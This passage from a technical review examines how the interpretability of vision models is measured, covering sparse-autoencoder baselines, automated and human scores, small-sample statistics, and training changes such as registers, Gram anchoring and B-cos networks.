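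On real language models, the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed some of the weights at random values or kept them close to their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. One baseline still leaves room for learning, because each direction can move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stays above 0.8, which allows a component of up to 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. Still, the score barely distinguishes the baselines from fully trained SAEs, so it can't be relied on to compare two vision models.

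A fair comparison also needs networks with random weights as a control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the features scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those of the trained models. The random models' features were easy to describe because they mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and they didn't become more abstract in later layers as the trained models' features did.

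The gap between trained and random models was clear in the smallest models and shrank in larger ones. If vision models behave the same way, a larger model could get a higher score without having learned anything easier to understand. Comparing models of different sizes therefore requires an untrained copy of each. For photographs, the equivalent of a single-token feature might be a feature that responds to a patch of plain blue.

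### Automatic scores disagree

Human tests are slow, so researchers would like an automatic score. One candidate is the autointerpretability score, which Chiaburu and colleagues adapted from work on language models. In this caption-based test, a language model guesses what a feature represents and then predicts its activations for ten test images, on a scale from 0 to 10. Five of the images activate the feature strongly and five are random.

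The language model explained one DINOv2 feature as green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. Its predictions for the grass squares were too high, often 9 instead of 5, but it ranked the squares well enough to score 0.76. Shuffling the captions lowered the average score for a set of features from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the captions describe.

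There is little evidence that the score matches human judgement. The user study covered only two features, and the researchers excluded five of the 21 people they recruited because their explanations were missing or very vague. Some of those five may have found the features hard to understand. The language model also did better than the remaining people, scoring 0.66 against their 0.51 for a feature that responds to branches and 0.88 against their 0.63 for one that responds to water. A feature may therefore score highly because a language model can work it out, even when people can't.

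Chiaburu and colleagues then compared seven measures across 27 combinations of model, dataset and type of SAE. The measures included reconstruction, sparsity, how similar the dictionary directions are to each other, and two scores intended to measure interpretability directly (autointerpretability and monosemanticity). Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of these correlations had the expected sign. The two interpretability scores didn't correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

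Part of the disagreement may come from how the study calculates monosemanticity. For feature $k$ and $n$ images, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MS}_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq l} a_i\, a_l\, s_{il}$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $s_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$. The sum is divided by the number of image pairs, whether or not the feature is active on them. A feature that is fully active on ten identical photographs out of 1,000, and inactive on the rest, scores only 0.00009, although it could hardly be more consistent. So the score partly measures how often a feature is active. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, it was highest for the SAEs with the most active features and lowest for those with the fewest.

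Whether an SAE appears to help depends on which score is used. In the last layer of DINOv2, raw units scored slightly higher than SAE features on monosemanticity (0.060 against 0.050) but lower on autointerpretability (0.28 against 0.35). The 2024 human experiments support the autointerpretability result, although they used different networks and a different kind of dictionary.

Scores can also disagree because they measure different things. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, distinguish between finding a feature for a given concept and finding a concept for a given feature. A search for "tiger" may find a feature that is active on every tiger, but that feature may also be active on cars. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, of which 50 match the 50 concepts on a researcher's list and the rest can't be interpreted.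 It would get a perfect score if the method starts from concepts, but a very low one if it starts from features.

### Scoring against labelled concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start from concepts labelled in photographs: attributes of birds, such as breast pattern, and objects in everyday scenes. For each concept, an algorithm selects at most three SAE features and counts the concept as present if any of them is active.

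F1 measures the match by combining the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases that are detected. Suppose five of ten birds have a red breast. A feature that is active on three of these birds and no others has an F1 of 0.75. Adding a second feature that is active on only the other two raises it to 1. Combining features this way works when the SAE has split a concept into several cases, but not when a concept requires two features at once, such as "striped" and "belly", because either one alone would count as a detection.

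Larger dictionaries get better matches by luck, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. They also test whether the matched features respond to the concept itself or to something that usually accompanies it. An image generator edits a photograph so that, for example, a plain breast becomes spotted and the rest of the bird stays the same. The features matched to "spotted" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. If $\Delta_{add}$ and $\Delta_{rem}$ are the average changes for the added and removed attributes, the score is

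$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

In a made-up example, the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of edited pairs and off in 5%, so $\Delta_{add}$ is 0.55. The "plain" features switch on in 10% and off in 50%, so $\Delta_{rem}$ is −0.40. The score is then 0.95 out of a possible 2.

Klotz and colleagues ran their own scores and three existing ones on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Only their scores clearly separated the trained SAEs from both controls on both datasets. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, and a score based on nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

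The edited photographs also exposed a problem with large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match with the labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The researchers recommend moderate sizes. This is a reason to try several dictionary sizes on each model in a comparison, since the common rule of a fixed number of features per dimension could give one model a suitable dictionary and another a dictionary that is too large.

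Like Network Dissection, these scores give a feature no credit for a concept that isn't on the list. They also don't yet rank vision models, because the study used models of different sizes, a Large CLIP and a Small DINOv2. A comparison of generations could use them alongside a human test, to check whether features follow a concept when nothing else in the photograph changes. The researchers should choose the main score before seeing any results, because with this many scores, at least one will probably favour each side.

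### Separating better models from better tools

Suppose a researcher compares the single units of VGG-16 with the dictionary directions of ResNet-50. The score rises from 77.1% to 85.1%, a gain of 8.0 points. Changing the model first lowers the score by 0.9 points, and changing the tool then raises it by 8.9. In the opposite order, the tool adds 4.4 points and the model adds 3.6. Averaged over the two orders, the tool contributes about 6.7 points and the model about 1.4.

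The four results are informative only together, because the dictionary helped ResNet-50 more than VGG-16. The published margins of error put the extra 4.5 points at somewhere between about 1.4 and 7.6. (This range is calculated here from the study's figures and covers only the variation between participants.) VGG and ResNet appeared a year apart, so the result says little about generations, but the same design would work for a longer period:

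| | Older tools: single units, original settings | Newer tools: stable SAE features, settings tuned per model |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, such as AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet | Most work up to 2020 | Rarely tested with people |
| Newer models, such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 | Rarely tested with people | Most work since 2025 |

Comparing models (rows) within one column shows whether they have become easier to understand, and comparing tools (columns) within one row shows whether the tools have improved. Much of the apparent progress since 2020 comes from comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one, which changes both the model and the tool. Testing people on SAE features from AlexNet and GoogLeNet, with the same pointing task as for DINOv3, would best separate the two effects.

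The older tools also need to be used fairly. Researchers used GoogLeNet to tune the usual settings for generating synthetic pictures, so photographs are the safer examples to show in both columns.

### Changing one thing at a time

A study of existing models can show whether newer ones are easier to understand, but not why, since DINOv3 differs from AlexNet in almost every respect. To find the cause, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one way.

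| What changes | What stays the same | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Size, from Small to Large | Design, images, training signal | Existing families may not qualify: Meta distilled the smaller DINOv3 models from the largest one |
| Training images, from 1 million to 100 million | Design, training signal, number of training steps | Larger collections usually contain different kinds of photograph |
| Training signal: labels, captions or images alone | Design, images | Every image needs both a label and a caption |
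| Design: convolutional network or transformer | Images, labels, approximate size | Layers don't correspond, so researchers have to match them by relative depth |

Each version needs several training runs with different seeds. Without them, nobody can tell whether a five-point difference between two training signals is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe.

Colin and colleagues chose features by their importance on a shared set of photographs, so the features they compared have roughly comparable roles in different models. A fair study should keep that method but include some photographs from outside ImageNet, and add a random sample of features to show whether the important ones are typical. It also needs a rule for counting features that are important for many photographs. In the 2026 study, CLIP's 1,677 places contained less than half as many different features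 as ViT-B's, so averaging over places gives a few of CLIP's features much more weight than averaging over features does.

Every model also needs its own chance level, as the forced-choice control showed. The pointing task needs the same check, in which people see uninformative examples and click anyway. Scores for untrained copies should appear next to those for trained models.

### The model is the sample

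If a claim is about foundation models in general, each model counts once, however many clicks the researchers collect.

Six models can't support much of a claim. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, then Spearman's correlation for six models without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{6(6^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{35}$$

There are 720 ways to order six models, all equally likely if the two rankings are unrelated. Counting the orders gives exact p-values. (The calculations in the rest of this section are original unless they are credited to a study.)

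| Correlation | Orders with a correlation at least this high | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.943 | 6 | 0.017 |
| 0.886 | 12 | 0.033 |
| 0.829 | 21 | 0.058 |
| 0.771 | 37 | 0.103 |

The correlation therefore has to be at least 0.886 for p to be below 0.05, and it can't take values between those in the table. Colin and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.91 and 0.84 between localizability and two properties of the models, but neither value is possible for six models without ties. The reported p-values, 0.011 and 0.036, are what Pearson's correlation would give. The nearest possible rank correlation below 0.84 has a p-value above 0.05, and the nearest one above 0.84 has a p-value below 0.05, so it's unclear whether the second result would be significant in an exact test.

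For the study's three interpretability scores, the published medians are enough to redo the test:

| Pair of scores | Published correlation | Rank correlation, exact p |
|---|---|---|
| Localizability and plausibility | 0.84 (p = 0.036) | 0.886 (p = 0.033) |
| Localizability and agreement | 0.82 (p = 0.046) | 0.829 (p = 0.058) |
| Plausibility and agreement | 0.80 (p = 0.059) | 0.657 (p = 0.175) |

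Only the link between localizability and plausibility passes. The paper also reports at least 27 correlations between an interpretability score and some other property of the models. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require p to be below 0.0019. With six models, even two identical rankings give p = 0.0028. The correction is strict because the tests overlap, but these correlations are still better treated as ideas to test on new models than as established findings.

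Comparing groups of models has the same problem. Both supervised models scored above all four foundation models on localizability. If the labels "supervised" and "foundation" were unrelated to the scores, the two supervised models would still have a 1 in 15 chance of taking the top two places. The p-value is therefore 0.067 in a one-sided test and 0.133 in a two-sided test. With only two models of one kind and four of the other, no result could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

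A lack of correlation is equally weak evidence when there are few models. The last column below is approximate and assumes a true correlation of 0.5:

| Models | Smallest significant rank correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.886 | 16% |
| 9 | 0.700 | 27% |
| 12 | 0.587 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.447 | 62% |
| 30 | 0.362 | 81% |

Zimmermann and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and interpretability in their human study, but its nine models were probably too few to detect a moderate one. They later found a correlation of roughly −0.5 to −0.6 across 835 models. Although many of those models are closely related and shouldn't count as independent, the correlation would be significant even if they amounted to only 20 independent designs. The weakness of the later result is its automated score, which may have a different chance level for each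 model.

### How to spend the human responses

In a pilot, Colin and colleagues checked how close smaller samples came to the overall average for 80 DINOv2 units. The typical error was 0.029 with ten units, 0.014 with 30 and 0.006 with 60. It was 0.038 with all 80 units but only one response for each. The pilot led them to test many features instead of testing each one repeatedly.

These errors are smaller than they would be in a real study because they measure the distance from the average of the same 80 units. The implied spread between units is about 0.10, so 60 units would estimate a whole model's average with an error of about 0.013, twice the published figure. The case for breadth still holds, and is even stronger for models.

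The localizability scores of the four foundation models have a standard deviation of about five points. The standard deviation for single responses is probably about 35 points, based on the pilot. With 4,800 responses per generation, a researcher could test three models with 1,600 features each, or 12 models with 400 features each. The standard error of the generation's average would be about 2.9 points with three models and 1.5 points with 12.

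A study of 12 older and 12 newer models could then detect a difference of six or seven points, roughly ViT-B's lead over CLIP, about 80% of the time. With 400 features per model in each of two bases, the study would need 19,200 responses. Measuring the chance levels equally well would take another 19,200, and testing 100 features in each basis from an untrained copy of every model would add 4,800.

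The cost of paying participants is no reason to stop at six models. Participants in the 2026 study received $2.95 each, or about ten cents per usable response. At that rate, all 43,200 responses would cost around $4,200 before the recruitment platform's fees. Training several SAEs on each of 24 models would probably cost more.

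## What makes a vision model easier to understand, and can training supply it?

A fair ranking would show which models people understand best, but a developer who wants a more interpretable model also needs to know what to change. Researchers have looked for properties shared by the models that are easier to understand. They have also changed how models are built or trained, but have rarely checked whether people understand the resulting models better.

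### Locality

The best predictor Colin and colleagues found in their 2026 study of six transformers was locality, meaning how far a feature's activation is concentrated in a small region. They measured it with the Hoyer score, the formula that the 2024 comparison of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 used to show how far a direction is spread over units. Applied to the pixels of a RISE heatmap, it is 1 when a single pixel holds all the activation and 0 when every pixel is equal. For a heatmap of four pixels, it is simply 2 minus $\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2$, the sum of the values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares:

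| Heatmap | $\lVert x\rVert_1$ | $\lVert x\rVert_2$ | Hoyer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused: 8, 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 8.12 | 0.77 |
| Diffuse: 3, 3, 2, 2 | 10 | 5.10 | 0.04 |

The researchers averaged this score over the nine photographs that most activate each feature, then over all the features of a model. The score doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so a compact spot on a wheel scores the same as equally bright pixels scattered over the whole photograph. The researchers therefore also measured how well each heatmap compresses, since grouped pixels take less space to store. Models with more compressible heatmaps tended to have higher interpretability scores, but the correlation was significant only for the score that measures agreement between descriptions.

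They also compared the models with several kinds of human judgement. Coarse similarity judgements concern broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, while fine ones concern differences within a category, such as between two butterflies. These are the correlations across the six models, with p-values in brackets:

| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
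|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 0.91 (0.011) | 0.99 (<0.001) | 0.82 (0.048) |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS data | 0.84 (0.036) | 0.85 (0.030) | 0.85 (0.03) |
| Coarse similarity, Levels data | 0.71 (0.11) | 0.60 (0.21) | 0.60 (0.21) |
| Fine similarity, Levels data | 0.20 (0.71) | 0.26 (0.62) | −0.06 (0.92) |
| Fine similarity, NIGHTS data | −0.41 (0.42) | −0.47 (0.35) | −0.33 (0.52) |
| Attending to the same regions as people | 0.14 (0.80) | 0.21 (0.70) | 0.30 (0.56) |

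With so few models, most results in this table are suggestive at best. The Levels dataset measures both coarse and fine similarity, and chance could easily produce the difference between its two values, 0.71 and 0.20. The link between locality and plausibility is the strongest, and if treated as an ordinary Pearson correlation, it would remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and coarse similarity may vary together, in which case data from six models can't show which one matters.

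Some of the link with locality may also come from the heatmaps. If RISE produces blurred maps for a model, the model's features look diffuse, and participants have poorer examples to learn from. The researchers then score the participants' clicks against the same kind of map.

### Why the 2023 study found no such link

Zimmermann and colleagues had already tested a similar idea on single units of convolutional networks. They expected people to do better on units with a sharp peak of activation in one place, so they measured the local contrast of each unit's activation map. Within each network, the rank correlation between this contrast and people's forced-choice scores was between −0.24 and 0.14. They also tried two measures of sparseness: how much of the map is inactive on average, and how many photographs leave the unit inactive everywhere. Neither predicted the scores well.

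Both results can be right, because the tasks differ. A diffuse unit is a handicap in the pointing task but not in a forced-choice task, since someone can tell which of two photographs is bluer without pointing to the blue. Polysemantic units may also have hidden a benefit of locality in 2023. A unit that is sharply active on wheels in one photograph and on cats' ears in the next is local but still confusing. Features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should have this problem less often.

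The 2023 study compared units within a network, whereas the 2026 study compared averages for whole models. A model could have more local features but be easier to understand for some other reason, such as having features closer to everyday categories. Locality would then predict which models are easier to understand without making any feature easier to understand. If locality itself helps, people should also do better on the more local features within each model. The 2026 data could help settle this, because each model has hundreds of tested features.

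### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each photograph that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the changed photograph correctly:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\epsilon$ limits its size, and $L$ is the error of the network $f_\theta$ on a photograph $x$ with label $y$. If a network doesn't respond to tiny, meaningless changes, activation maximisation has to draw larger shapes.

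In the 2023 study, people did better with synthetic pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, but with photographs they did about equally well on every model. Adversarial training therefore made the synthetic pictures more useful, but there is little sign that it made the units themselves easier to understand. It also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, which is a fairly large sacrifice for clearer pictures.

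### Register tokens

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced bright specks in the attention maps of large transformers to a few unusual patch tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most were below 100. These outliers were usually on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as part of a plain wall.

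The outliers contained little information about their own patches. A linear classifier could recover an ordinary token's position 42% of the time, but an outlier's only 23%. Yet a single outlier was enough to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of the time, compared with 17% for an ordinary token. The model seems to replace information about unneeded patches with information about the whole image.

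Darcet and colleagues added a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. In models trained this way, the outliers disappeared from the patches. ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2, stayed the same for a supervised transformer and fell by 0.1 points for OpenCLIP. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. An algorithm that finds objects without labels improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset with DINOv2, but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

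Moving outliers off the image may not require retraining. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten units in one layer of an OpenCLIP model were consistently very active wherever outliers formed. They added one blank token to the input, copied each of these units' highest activation into it, and set the units to zero everywhere else. This moved the outliers off the image and left accuracy unchanged. Setting the units to zero without moving their activations reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the model relies on what they compute.

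*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, a replication by Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), confirmed that DINOv2 models with registers have cleaner attention maps and are 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate. But some specks in attention maps were not on high-norm tokens, and some small models had outliers too. In Swin, high-norm tokens formed meaningful clusters instead of isolated specks. Registers may therefore do little for designs other than DINOv2.

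### A cleaner map can be a worse explanation

In a model with registers, the class token attends to both patches and registers, but an attention map shows only the patches. If 90% of the class token's attention goes to registers and 10% to patches, mostly those showing a cat, the rescaled map still shows the cat clearly.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested how much this matters in DINOv2. They recomputed the last attention step using only the patches and compared the result with the normal output. The two matched almost perfectly in the Small and Base models, but not in the Large and Giant models, where the cosine similarity for one photograph with a very clean map was −0.009, so the two were essentially unrelated.

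The information in the registers originally came from the patches, so the model still uses the image, but the last layer's map no longer shows which parts. Removing the registers doesn't fully solve this, because the Giant model without them mostly carries its answer forward from earlier layers. Lappe and Giese suggest building models without registers and without a class token in the hidden layers. They haven't shown how much this would reduce accuracy.

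In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on register tokens and high-norm (outlier) patch tokens in the Small version of DINOv2. A language model described the register features mostly as objects and other high-level concepts, and the outlier features as textures and backgrounds. Removing a register token's five most active features lowered the similarity between the model's normal and altered representations by 48%, compared with 0.3% for an outlier token.

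However, removing the five *least* active register features lowered it by 47%, so the damage has little to do with what the features represent. The researchers themselves attribute the damage to a general failure once two or more registers stop working. The comparison with outliers is also doubtful, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in the Small DINOv2. Varma and colleagues picked the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms. Such a group can be picked in any model, even one without outliers, so they may have studied ordinary background patches.

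### DINOv3's objective for local features

Long training makes DINO models better at recognising whole images but eventually makes their patch tokens worse. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, saw this in models above about 300 million parameters. Gram anchoring counters it by comparing the model with an earlier checkpoint whose patch tokens were still good:

$$\mathcal{L}_{Gram} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\rVert_F^2$$

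Each row of $X_S$ is one patch's vector in the current model, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ holds the vectors for the same patches in the earlier checkpoint. The two products list the similarity of every pair of patches. Suppose two wheel patches had a similarity of 0.9 in the earlier checkpoint, and each had a similarity of 0.2 to a wall patch. If the wheel patches' similarity to each other has fallen to 0.6 and their similarity to the wall patch has risen to 0.5, all three similarities have changed by 0.3. The penalty adds up the squared changes and counts each pair in both orders, so it is 6 × 0.3², or 0.54.

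The penalty depends only on similarities, so rotating the model's whole representation leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty also doesn't require a feature to be active in one small region or to match a human concept. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested two other properties that the penalty doesn't directly control: whether patches match across different views of a scene, and whether a patch's original appearance can be recovered from its token. Anchoring to a checkpoint of the original DINO clearly improved matching in a Base model. In a Large model, it didn't consistently improve matching but did improve the recovery of appearance in deep layers.

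Colin and colleagues treat DINOv3 as an encouraging case, because it is very capable and its features were much easier to locate than DINOv2's. There are several reasons not to credit Gram anchoring with this yet:

- Siméoni and colleagues also changed the data, the model size, the way the model encodes position and the training schedule.
- The Base model that people saw is a distilled one, so it learned from a teacher that had gone through Gram anchoring.
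- CLIP has no such objective, yet its features were just as easy to locate.
- People's descriptions of DINOv3's features were hardly more plausible than those of DINOv2's.

The last point also casts doubt on locality as the explanation. If locality and plausibility correlate at 0.99, two models with nearly equal plausibility must have fairly similar locality. DINOv3's lead over DINOv2 in locality can be at most about a third of the range across the six models, and is probably much smaller. The study does not report this limit, which is calculated from its rounded scores. Something other than average locality probably accounts for much of the gap in localizability.

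A better test would compare one model before and after anchoring. *HERO* (2026), a model for microscope images of tissue, has both versions. Its makers trained it normally, then for 20,000 more steps with the Gram penalty added, using a frozen checkpoint from before its patch tokens had degraded. Researchers could train SAEs on both versions and give people the pointing task, although the participants would need to know some pathology. Researchers would also need a third version, trained for the same extra steps without the penalty, because the extra training could affect the results by itself.

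### B-cos networks

Instead of looking for a better way to explain an ordinary network, *B-cos Networks* (2022) changes the network so that an exact explanation comes with every output. A B-cos unit scales its weights $w$ to length 1, written $\hat{w}$, and shrinks the usual weighted sum when the input $x$ points in a different direction from the weights:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}^\top x$$

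When $B$ is 1, this is an ordinary linear unit with scaled weights. Take weights of (0.6, 0.8), $B$ = 2 and two inputs of the same length:

| Input | Cosine with weights | Linear output | B-cos output | Contribution of each input value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.8 and 3.2 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 and 0 |

The weights have to resemble the input to produce a large output, so training pushes them towards patterns that matter for the task. For any one photograph, the whole network also reduces to a single table of weights. Multiplying these by the pixel values gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. Ordinary networks with ReLU units can be reduced in a similar way, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that their weights generally don't line up with the input, so the result is hard to read.

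*B-cos GNNs* describes B-cos networks as competitive in computer vision, which suggests that the loss in accuracy is modest. The 2022 paper evaluated B-cos explanations with attribution scores and by inspection, neither of which shows that people can use them. BagNet's maps also add up to its class scores, yet people in the HIVE study struggled to tell which of four maps belonged to the right class. B-cos maps may be easier to read because of the alignment, but they would need to be tested the same way. Each map also explains only one output and doesn't show whether features in the middle of the network can be named.

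### Training on human similarity judgements

If models that group things as people do are easier to understand, training a model on human similarity judgements might help. Muttenthaler and colleagues try this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. Their method, AligNet, uses odd-one-out judgements, in which a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least. They adjust a teacher model to imitate people's choices, then fine-tune other models to imitate the teacher.

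For example, a model might represent a buffalo as more similar to grass than to a spider, because buffaloes often stand on grass in photographs. It would then pick the spider as the odd one out. If people pick the grass, training moves the model's representations of the buffalo and the spider closer together.

Fine-tuning improved agreement with people most on coarse judgements, but it also improved agreement on fine ones, even though the original human data mostly reflect broad categories. In one of the three settings, the fine-tuned models' answers matched the majority human answer more often than people agreed with each other (89.21%). According to Colin and colleagues, earlier work found that this kind of alignment helps models retrieve similar images but may hurt classification.

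None of this shows that single features become easier to understand. If fine-tuning mainly changes how whole images relate to one another, the features of individual patches could stay much the same. The pointing study by Colin, Oliver and Serre, which included a fine-tuned DINOv2, is the right kind of test but too small to give a precise answer.

### What has been tested on people?

| Change | What improved | Evidence from people | Accuracy |
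|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Synthetic pictures | Better scores with pictures, no clear gain with photographs | Usually falls |
| Registers | Look of attention maps, object discovery | None in these studies | Between −0.1 and +0.7 points |
| Gram anchoring | Similarity between patches, segmentation | Only for DINOv3 as a whole | Effect not isolated |
| B-cos units | Attribution scores, look of the maps | None in the 2022 paper | Competitive |
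| Human similarity judgements | Agreement on the odd one out | One small pointing study | Depends on the task |

A better-looking explanation is weak evidence that a model is easier to understand. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, which were the hardest to locate. Similarly, with registers, the tidiest maps came from large models, where the maps described the output worst. Segmentation and object discovery are less subjective, but they measure whether an algorithm can use the patch tokens, and an algorithm, unlike a person, can combine hundreds of features at once.

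### Could a model learn the score instead?

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that models won't become interpretable unless developers optimise for it directly. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* proposes optimising its automated score, the MIS. But a score that is a good guide to existing models can stop being one once models are trained to raise it, because training favours the easiest ways to raise the score, which may not make the models easier to understand.

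A network could raise its MIS in several ways without becoming easier to understand. The MIS shares the forced-choice task's shortcut, so a unit could score well just because its weakly activating photographs all look alike. The score also uses only the extremes of each unit's range. A unit could respond consistently to dogs in its top few photographs and to something unrelated at ordinary activations, which account for most of what it does. A network could also raise its average score by having more units that detect simple features such as plain colours, which may be why the ResNet-50's MIS peaked so early in training.

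Locality has the same weakness. A dog feature could get a higher Hoyer score by activating on only one patch of each dog, without representing anything different. The model could also move information about the wider scene to places the test doesn't cover. Colin and colleagues trained their SAEs only on patch tokens, so their test misses anything stored in register tokens. They also excluded features active on more than 10% of patches. This removed only 7 to 90 candidates from each current model, but a model trained for locality might put much more information in such features.

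Keeping accuracy fixed would rule out the crudest of these tricks but not all of them, since the GoogLeNet with deliberately misleading pictures lost less than half a point of accuracy. The better safeguard is to test people on something the training didn't target. If a model is trained for a high MIS, people should also find its moderate activations easier to predict, and if it is trained for locality, people should describe its features more accurately. Researchers would also need to report how much of the model's output the tested features explain, so that hiding the difficult parts lowers the result.

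In one encouraging precedent, the ViT trained to match human importance maps also became more like people on a task outside its training. That result concerns the model's behaviour, and nobody seems to have shown similar transfer for an interpretability score.
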